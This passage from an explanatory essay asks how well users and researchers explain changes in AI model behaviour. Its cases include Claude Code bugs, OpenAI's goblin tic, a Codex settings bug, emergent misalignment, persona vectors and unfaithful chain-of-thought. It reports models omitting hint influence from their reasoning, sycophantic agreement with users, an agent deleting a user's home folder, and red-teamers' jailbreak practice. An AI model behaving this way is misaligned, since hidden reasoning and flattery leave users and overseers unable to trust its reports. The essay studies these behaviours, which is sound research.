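The bug fits the complaints about forgetfulness especially well. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used odd tools. The deletions also meant that Anthropic's servers had to reprocess text they would normally have stored, and the company thinks this is why some users ran through their allowances so quickly. The bug went out on March 26, the same day Anthropic announced the tighter peak-hour limits. Either could have made a user's allowance run out faster from then on, but only the new limits were public at the time.

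Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. They credit users who sent in their conversations or posted examples that others could reproduce. Afterwards they gave the faulty code and the surrounding code to two models, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Which parts of the audit held up

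Claude's behavior in those logs clearly changed, but Anthropic's three changes explain little of it because the dates don't fit. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only a week of the deletion bug and none of the period with the length limits. Adaptive thinking, which Cherny had mentioned, arrived at about the right time, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes in April.

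The way the user worked may also have changed. He ran one to three sessions at once in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code only in February, so the good period, which starts on January 30, includes at least two days with an older model. The audit's percentages also imply that this period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,400 in the middle period and 14,900 in the last one.

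One of the audit's most striking figures is probably worthless as evidence. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early or avoid responsibility was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behavior, adding each phrase it searched for after an incident, so it apparently wasn't running before March 8.

The explanation that Claude was reasoning less held up fairly well. Lower effort reduces reasoning by design, and Cherny found invented facts in turns where Claude did no reasoning. The idea that hiding the reasoning mattered did not hold up. By the audit's own estimates, reasoning had already shrunk by two-thirds before Anthropic hid any of it. Anthropic says that a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, which made the bug harder to reproduce. If this was the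 change criticized in the audit, it was not entirely cosmetic, but it protected users from a bug.

The evidence for rationing is weak. The audit checked whether reasoning was shorter during American working hours and found that after March 8 it was longer, at about 589 characters compared with 485 in the evening and at night. It then took a wider spread between hours as a sign that Anthropic was rationing. The highest hourly figure had risen from 2.6 times the lowest to 8.8 times, but that high figure comes from 13 passages at 1 a.m. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had only 50 passages, the ratio is 2.6 again.

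Many users accused Anthropic of a secret downgrade. The change can reasonably be called a downgrade, since Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence as the default, but it was not secret, because Claude Code showed a notice and the public changelog listed it. Many people miss such notices, though, and one Hacker News commenter learned of the new default only after the quality of his output "nosedived".

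Anthropic said it made the three changes to shorten waits and reduce token use. All three would also have saved computing power if they had worked as planned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company as saying that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. This makes the users' theory about motive more plausible, but a company with computing power to spare might also want faster answers.

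### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's models developed a stranger habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

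Users and staff noticed another rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the goblins clustered in chats where the user had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities on offer. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Everything else produced 97.5% of the responses and 33.3% of the mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

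The ratio of 78 points to Nerdy, but the cause could have been either its system prompt, which asked for playful language, or its separate reward during training. To examine the reward, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's outputs for the same training task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, so OpenAI had been unknowingly rewarding the model for using them.

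The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so a habit strengthened in one setting can appear in another. OpenAI also reuses some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

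This is a good explanation, and several independent measurements agree with it. However, OpenAI did not publish an ablation comparing models trained with and without the reward, and users cannot run one themselves. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions to stop the model from mentioning goblins. It also published a command for starting Codex without that line, so any user can test what the line does.

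One forum commenter had a simpler theory, that the model had picked up the nickname "Research Goblin", which Simon Willison had given GPT-5 on his blog. The timing and the nerdiness both seemed to fit. The commenter withdrew the theory after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the blog post. Most folk theories can't be refuted this clearly.

The commenter had also asked why the model talked about goblins under the Nerdy prompt at all. A reward can only strengthen something that the model already does sometimes, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins before it was rewarded for doing so. The sightings from April 2025 also predate OpenAI's timeline, which starts with GPT-5.1, although the company acknowledges that the habit may have begun earlier.

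### Codex, and a bug that OpenAI missed

In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person found Codex really good in preview but almost unusable after the general release. Similar reports increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025, and OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that they had found no single large fault.

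OpenAI's engineers did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also dropped each time Codex summarized a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions were long enough to need this. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, which did better with simple setups in OpenAI's tests, so part of the decline may have come from users' habits. The engineers ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes. Some users had complained that Codex had got slower, but the engineers found that response times had improved overall.

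Some of those users may still have been right. From October 1, Codex had been deleting certain settings from the programs it launched, as a security measure. Those programs used the settings to find shared libraries of code, and without them some silently switched to much slower libraries. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes how he traced the fault to a particular change in the code, wrote a short test that showed the settings were missing, and measured the effect. One calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 without it. He reported the problem on January 8, 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked him in the release notes.

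This is the best attribution by an outsider in any of these incidents. A user could find the change and show what it did because the fault was in the harness, the Codex command-line program, whose code OpenAI publishes. Nobody outside the company could have investigated the model or its servers in the same way.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without protections. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake.

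### How the claims scored

| Incident | Detection claims | Attribution claims | Intervention claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Right, but testers did not name sycophancy | Testers offered none | None to score |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Right for the users whom the bugs affected | Throttling: no support, and bugs explain the reports | None to score |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Right | Less reasoning: largely right. Hidden text: wrong. Rationing: unproven | Turning off adaptive thinking: users disagreed |
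| Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026 | Right, and word counts confirmed it | Blog post: wrong, and withdrawn | None to score |
| Codex, September 2025 to January 2026 | Partly right, with several small faults | Deleted settings: right, with proof | Restoring the settings: worked |

Users were much better at noticing a change than at explaining it. The two explanations that did well, about shorter reasoning and deleted settings, both came from people who had measured something on their own computers. The theories about throttling and rationing concerned what was happening inside a company, which the people proposing them had no way to observe.

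Specific complaints also led developers to the cause. An engineer can search for a Thai word, a missing file or a goblin, but a complaint like "It feels dumber", even when true, gives them almost nowhere to start.

### Complaints that never got an explanation

In 2024, many users agreed with a Reddit post claiming that Claude had been "dumbed down". Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the system that runs it, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. Users had made similar complaints that April, which Anthropic also denied. Some people later said that performance was back to normal. The article suggests that people get used to a model and come to expect too much, and that outputs vary anyway.

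This may well have been a false alarm, but the only evidence for that is the company's own statement. The Reddit user had blamed the website, but Albert did not mention its system prompt in his statement.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also raised the possibility of habituation during the Claude Code complaints. A week later Anthropic published the three changes. Habituation could have explained some people's complaints and the changes other people's. Like any other attribution claim, habituation needs evidence, in this case that people's ratings of an unchanged model fall over time.

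People can support a justified complaint with bad evidence. On April 12, 2026, according to VentureBeat, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy on its hallucination benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, which it called proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's dates, none of its three changes was in effect when BridgeMind posted. Anthropic had already reversed the effort setting and fixed the deletion bug, and it had not yet added the length limits.

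Nolan cites another weak piece of evidence, from the security company Veracode. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of Veracode's coding tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. The figures are nearly equal and compare different models, so they don't show whether Claude Code got worse that spring.

Two more recent sets of complaints remain unexplained, and neither appears to have led to a published investigation. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users said that the model no longer worked for hours at its highest effort setting, and one went back to GPT-5.4. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News comments from September 1 and 2, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. One user called it "absolutely horrendous", while others defended it. The site exists to document AI's downsides, so it is a poor guide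 to how common such opinions were.

### Why these incidents give no hit rate

The detection column can't be read as a success rate, because developers mostly publish an investigation when they have found something. Suppose users raise the alarm 20 times, and developers find a fault in five of those cases and publish only those five. Users will appear to have been right every time. If the developers found every fault, users were right a quarter of the time. If the developers missed another five, as OpenAI at first missed the deleted settings in Codex, users were right half the time. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of alarms led developers to a fault or how many faults they missed, and the companies may not know how many they missed either.

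Some users are always complaining that a model has got worse, if only because they happened to get several bad responses. Any fault that lasts for weeks will therefore coincide with complaints, including some from people it never affected. In the 2025 incident, about 70% of Claude Code users had no misrouted messages. The other bugs may have affected some of them, but many who were sure that Claude had got worse could have been mistaken, even though the complaints as a whole were justified.

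Users also fail to notice some faults. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that on one type of chip its software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Anthropic didn't mention any complaints in its account of the discovery. Any fair measure of how well users detect changes would count faults like this as misses.

For nearly all of the causes, the only source is the company responsible. There is good reason to believe the technical details, because the accounts are specific and embarrassing, and a company protecting its reputation could have kept quiet. A company's statements about its motives are harder to accept, because outsiders cannot check what anyone intended. For example, "We never intentionally degrade our models" can be true of the weights even if the company knowingly lowers the default effort.

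Anthropic's first answers were also incomplete in both incidents. In 2025 it reported a fault lasting 56.5 hours, when the problems had lasted for weeks. In 2026, according to Nolan, the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The deletion bug was still active when Cherny attributed the shorter reasoning to settings that users could change. He may not have known about the bug, but a user who accepted his explanation would have dropped a justified complaint.

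Measuring how often practitioners are right would require a list of complaints compiled before anyone knew the causes, and an outsider who ran the same prompts every day to see when behavior changed.

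## Explanations checked against training and internal workings

Practitioners can usually see only a model's inputs and outputs. Some researchers can also compare a model before and after a stage of training, train two models that differ in one respect, or measure the activity inside a model while it answers. They have used these methods to test three popular theories: that human raters taught chatbots to overuse words such as "delve", that tokenization makes models miscount letters, and that a chatbot is playing a character.

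### Did human raters cause "delve"?

In 2024, people noticed that "delve" had become far more common in scientific papers and suspected that researchers were writing with ChatGPT. One popular theory of why ChatGPT used the word so much blamed the people who rate a model's answers during training. The journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" is more common in the English of some of these raters, such as Nigerians.

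Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had spread between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then tried to explain the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human scientists did. One of these, "delves", had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in the abstracts.

The 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just reproducing its training text. Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against the Nigerian theory. But that test could easily have missed a regional difference, because most of the regional samples contained only about a million words, and "delve" appeared about once in every 1.7 million words of the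 2020 abstracts.

To test the raters' role, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. They found no significant preference overall. When one abstract's first sentence contained "delve", participants chose the other about 58% of the time. The word had a bad reputation by then, so this result is weak evidence of what raters liked before ChatGPT came out.

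Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of a small Llama model. One had only been pretrained, while Meta had trained the other further, partly on human preferences. Both versions received the first halves of the same 9,853 abstracts and continued them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the further-trained version's. Of 32 words that researchers had already identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common after the further training.

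This is good evidence that something in the later training causes the overuse. It doesn't show that the raters are responsible, because Meta also trained the second version to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward therefore ran another rating experiment, mostly with people in Africa. They used 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. In each pair, one version had many more of the words that the later training had made more common.

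Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This is highly significant in the main analysis, but that analysis counts all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Juzek and Ward report that this figure differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, the rate expected by chance. The gap from 50% is about one and a half standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in eight.

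The experiment also can't explain "delve" itself. Juzek and Ward left out every abstract that contained the word because people had become wary of it. Participants may have been wary of "nuanced" too, as they chose the wordier version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't.

Research on other verbal habits gives the rater theory some further support. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested four reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices to score answers during training. All four scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. But most of the gain came from the extra length, since a different clause of the same length raised scores almost as much. In one set of sentences, only two of the four models gave "rather than" a clearly higher score than the other clause.

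*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that later training can also remove a habit. A Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words after pretraining and none after Meta's further training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of correcting a statement they have just made. It attributes the habit to training on human feedback but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare models from before and after that training.

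The general theory, that later training causes the overuse, is well supported. The raters' taste is a plausible reason, but nobody has demonstrated it, and there is no evidence for the Nigerian version of that explanation. OpenAI could go further in its goblin inquiry because it had the reward and could check which outputs scored higher. A decisive test for "delve" would be to train two copies of a model on the same human preference data, except that in one copy's data the suspect words would appear equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

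### Do models miscount letters because they can't see them?

For years, many chatbots answered "two" when people asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenization. GPT-4o's software splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry" and gives the model a number for each piece, so the model never receives the individual letters.

Tokenization makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. For the r's in "strawberry", that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A model has a limited vocabulary of tokens, so in principle it could learn how many of each letter every token contains and add up the counts. A wrong answer could mean that the model hasn't learned the spelling of "berry", or that it has learned it but adds incorrectly.

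In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) examined which words lead models to miscount letters. They asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with mistakes on 17% of words, while most of the models made mistakes on more than half. The table shows how strongly errors were associated with features of the word, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

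| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Repeated letters were the main problem. The models seldom listed letters that weren't in the word, and they usually counted a letter correctly if it appeared once. When a letter appeared twice, they did about equally badly whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models mainly have difficulty with counting and that tokenization is not fundamental.

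The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The study gave the models every word as tokens, so the results can't show how the models would have done with separate letters. A model could also produce the same pattern in a simpler way, by knowing which letters a word contains and always answering "one". It would be right about letters that appear once and wrong about repeated letters, without counting anything.

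Some models do something close to this. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to count a letter that appeared one, two or three times in a word. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". The researchers then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the correct count from the model's internal activity at the end of the word. On words not used in its training, the probe was right more than 80% of the time at most layers, including in cases where the model then answered incorrectly.

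The researchers also tracked how likely each answer was at successive stages of the calculation. The last layers tended to lower the probability of the correct count, and in one Qwen model the final layer's components together lowered it by about 17 percentage points. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't prove that the model could have used it. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models have no information about letters.

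Retraining gives the clearest evidence that tokenization matters. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, but in one model of each pair they added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, so missing information about spelling causes some of the errors. But the model with the spellings still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong, and neither model could spell any word backwards. These were small models with no chatbot training, so the proportions may differ for a commercial chatbot.

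Another way to separate the causes is to change the tokens while keeping the length the same. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models for the length of English words and of random strings with the same number of letters. The random strings split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. The models did better on this task with the random strings, even though they could never have seen them before, and this result fits the tokenization theory well. Across all six tasks, however, only 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random text showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the models did better with random text.

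Tokenization therefore does make letters hard for models, but it isn't the only cause of their errors. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) also found that models counted b's more accurately than a's in strings split into tokens the same way, perhaps because of how common each letter is in ordinary text.

### Whether current models still fail

The strongest models now get most such questions right if they reason first. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that large reasoning models spell words out letter by letter, which turns the hidden letters into tokens the model can use. GPT-4 never managed to work out a text from a record of someone's keystrokes, while GPT-5 always did. The improvement depends on how much the model can reason. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 14% of a set of ciphers at low effort and 38% at high effort, where it used about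 24,000 tokens each time.

Models still do poorly on other tasks with letters. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a long text, and the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. Rabe and colleagues noted in January 2026 that recent models could answer the "strawberry" question but still failed on small variations of it, so a user who tries only that question will think the problem has been fixed.

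Products also differ in which model they run. In September 2026, a video spread of ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's, just after it had spelled the word correctly with all four (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). Hidden letters are a poor explanation for this mistake, because voice mode had already listed every letter aloud. An OpenAI employee said that voice mode ran on an older model, which could pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so here.

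### Is the chatbot playing a character?

In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, a researcher writing under the name janus published the essay *Simulators*. It argues that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. Text on the internet comes from many kinds of people, and to predict it well a model must be able to continue it in the voice of any of them. The essay calls the resulting characters simulacra and distinguishes them from the model, which can produce a liar's words without being a liar, much as a novelist can.

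Many heavy users came to hold a simpler version, in which the chatbot is a model playing a helpful assistant and an odd reply is a slip into another role. This theory predicts that traits occur together, so training a model toward one habit of an unpleasant character should bring out the character's other habits too.

Researchers saw something like this in early 2025, when models trained to write insecure computer code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect in GPT-4o. The researchers used a tool to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. After the model was trained on bad advice in a narrow field, one feature became much more active. In ordinary text, that feature responded most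 strongly to the words of morally dubious characters.

The researchers then changed the feature directly. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced them. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to undo most of the damage. Changing the suspected cause changed the behavior, which is far better evidence than a resemblance between two replies.

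Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a general method, using two small open models:

1. The researchers choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and write some system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it.
2. They record the model's internal activity while it answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. They subtract one average from the other, *v* = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait), which gives a direction called a persona vector.
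4. They add a multiple of *v* to the model's activity as it writes, and check whether the trait gets stronger.

It did get stronger for all three main traits: sycophancy, making things up, and being evil. When further training changed one of these traits, the model's activity had usually shifted along the matching vector.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, January 2026) measured the closest thing to what users mean by slipping out of character. It recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles. This activity differed most according to how closely the role resembled the ordinary assistant. Coding conversations kept the models close to their usual assistant activity, while emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own nature made them drift from it. Limiting this drift made harmful answers less common.

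These studies confirm that models represent something like character traits, that these traits influence many kinds of answer, and that a conversation can shift them. They don't show that a complete character with its own wishes produces the replies. The researchers use "persona" to mean a pattern of numbers, and a direction for sycophancy represents only one trait.

The broader claim that a model *is* a simulator is too vague to test in this way. A polite reply could come from a polite character, a rude one from a rude character, and an inconsistent one from a change of character, so no reply could count against the theory. Users who explain a single strange answer as a slip into another role may be right, but they also can't test their explanation, because they can't measure the drift in a closed model.

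In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) show how one could test whether beliefs belong to the model or to a particular conversation, which the theory leaves vague. They let a model reason for a while, copied the conversation several times at that point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each copy. Beliefs changed enough during the reasoning that it can be useful to treat a single conversation as having its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled the question.

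### Asking the model why

The easiest way to get a theory about a model is to ask it, and it usually gives a fluent, plausible answer. Sarkar argued on conceptual grounds that such answers are just more generated text. Researchers have since compared some of these answers with what happened inside the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process estimated the size of the answer while another, running in parallel, computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

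Claude learned from people's explanations, and its own explanation describes well how people add. Training also gave it a way of adding that no text describes, and nothing required its explanation to match the way it actually adds. The tracing method has limits, since it works on a simplified copy of the model and gave Anthropic a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. For this sum, though, the researchers could check their account by interfering with the parts involved.

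The reasoning a model writes before its answer might be more reliable than an explanation it gives afterward, but it still often leaves out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

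Practitioners can learn more from what Claude's reasoning mentions than from what it omits. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint affected Claude's answer, and that Claude mentions 25% of the hints it uses and none that it doesn't use. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability that the hint affected the answer falls only from 50% to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, o4-mini's accuracy on ciphers fell when it had less room to write. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily decode a long cipher that way.

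Newer models are still easy to sway. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a shopping website. When the site indicated that other shoppers preferred a product, the models chose it about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with a lot of reasoning, compared with about 50% without the message. More reasoning did help them resist a preselected option, reducing how often they kept it from 92% to 86%. The researchers measured these influences by randomly changing the page and counting the models' choices, rather than by asking the models what had influenced them.

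### What models can report about themselves

Models' reports about themselves are sometimes informative. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), Anthropic tested whether Claude could notice a change to its internal activity. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation. They then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

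With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Sometimes it did so before the concept had appeared in its reply, so in those cases it can't have been reading its own words. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought. This looks like a real ability, but an unreliable one even under conditions chosen to suit it. When Claude did detect the concept, it often added details about the experience that the researchers could not verify.

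Smolin and Wilder's 2026 study is more encouraging about another kind of self-report. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, and presented each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, putting pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

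A user can therefore put some trust in a strong model's statement that it thinks something is 70% likely, at least as a guide to what it will do next. But the study compared outputs only with other outputs, so it doesn't show whether a model can say why it holds a view. A model could be consistent and still give a false account of how it reached its view, as Claude did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

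Questions about the product are harder still, because the answer may not be inside the model. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT also said it was running on GPT-6, but according to the OpenAI employee, the model was GPT-Live-1. A model can give its own name if the name is in the system prompt or the model learned it in training, but it cannot look up which server it is on or what settings it had last month.

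### When the model agrees with the user's theory

People often include their theory in the question they use to test it. Someone who asks "Have they made you lazier to save money?" has supplied a change, a cause and a motive, and all three become part of the text the model continues. Training on human approval makes this worse, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an extreme case of such agreement, but milder forms are common. The model can also produce arguments that the user hadn't thought of, which makes the theory look better supported even though the exchange has added no new evidence.

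During the Claude Code complaints of April 2026, some users suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to free up computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic denied any connection. Axios reported that the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude itself. Claude replied that Anthropic had made configuration changes that reduced "default thinking depth across all surfaces including claude.ai", but that claims it had been secretly weakened were overstated.

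This reply sounds balanced, and it was partly right, since Anthropic had lowered the default effort in Claude Code. But Boris Cherny had already posted about that setting in March. Claude could not inspect its own past settings, so it must have relied on text from elsewhere, such as the public argument it was supposed to settle. Anthropic's confirmation to Axios covered only Claude Code, so the reply's claim about every surface has no support. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the bug that was deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and the part of the reply that Axios quoted does not mention it.

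The model answered Moorhead's question by summarizing the dispute as if it had witnessed it. A model that can search the web may summarize such disputes quite well, and a user can check the summary by asking for the announcements behind it and reading them. To see how much the question shapes the answer, a user can open two new chats and ask in one why Claude has got worse and in the other why it has improved. If both replies give confident reasons, neither is worth much as an explanation.

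Beliefs can also change the conversation. In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental health support chatbot. Beforehand, they told some people that it cared about them, others that it was manipulative and wanted to sell them something, and the rest that it had no motives. Every group used the same two chatbots, with some people getting one built on GPT-3 and others a much simpler program based on ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

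Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it afterward, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. With GPT-3, people who expected a caring chatbot wrote more positively over time, and so did the chatbot, while conversations in the manipulative group became more negative. The effect was weaker with the simpler program, which adapted less to what people wrote.

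A user's experience can therefore be accurate and still be poor evidence for their explanation of it. People in the caring group had warmer conversations partly because they expected to. A rumor that a model has been downgraded might work similarly, if users who believe it write shorter, more irritable prompts and get worse answers. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of an unchanged model's users that it had been downgraded, then having someone who doesn't know which users were told grade the answers.

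## How well experienced people predict what models will do

Predicting what a model will do is a harder test of a theory than explaining what it has already done, since users can nearly always think of a reason afterwards. Someone with a correct theory of the model should predict well. Several studies have compared people's predictions with what models then did.

### When experience leads to good intuition

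Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust an experienced person's hunches. Daniel Kahneman, whose school studied biases in judgment, and Gary Klein, whose school studied how skilled people make decisions at work, concluded together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the answer depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people need immediate, accurate feedback to learn from experience, and that they can get it only if the task is predictable.

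The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments that meet these conditions "kind" and those that don't "wicked". Board games are kind because the rules are clear and players soon see the results of a move. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a blog post about Hogarth's idea, counts computer science as kind too, since programming tools point out errors at once. Prompt writing is less kind, because nothing warns the writer that a line has no effect.

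An environment can be predictable enough to learn from and still involve a lot of luck. A poker player sometimes loses with the best play, but over thousands of hands can learn which plays win more often. Similarly, a practitioner can learn how a model tends to behave despite the randomness in its replies, given enough attempts. Unannounced updates are a worse obstacle because they change the patterns the practitioner is trying to learn. There may be little pattern to learn in the effects of small wording changes, since the Wharton researchers found no way to predict which questions a polite prompt would help with.

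Red-teamers get the quickest feedback. They can usually see within seconds whether a model has produced the forbidden answer, and can make hundreds of attempts in a week. They are well placed to learn which attacks tend to work on a particular model, at least until its developer changes it. But a success doesn't show why the attack worked, so someone could get better at breaking models for years while being wrong about why their attacks work.

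How much feedback developers get depends on how they test their prompts. Those who run a fixed set of test cases before and after every change learn what each change does. Developers who read only two or three replies learn much less, and may not hear about a bad answer until a customer complains weeks later.

Casual users get the worst feedback. They often ask a model something because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell whether the reply is right, and they miss many errors.

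### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested a skill AI researchers need, which is judging which ideas are worth trying. They used pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two techniques for getting a model to break its rules. The task was to say, from descriptions without results, which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

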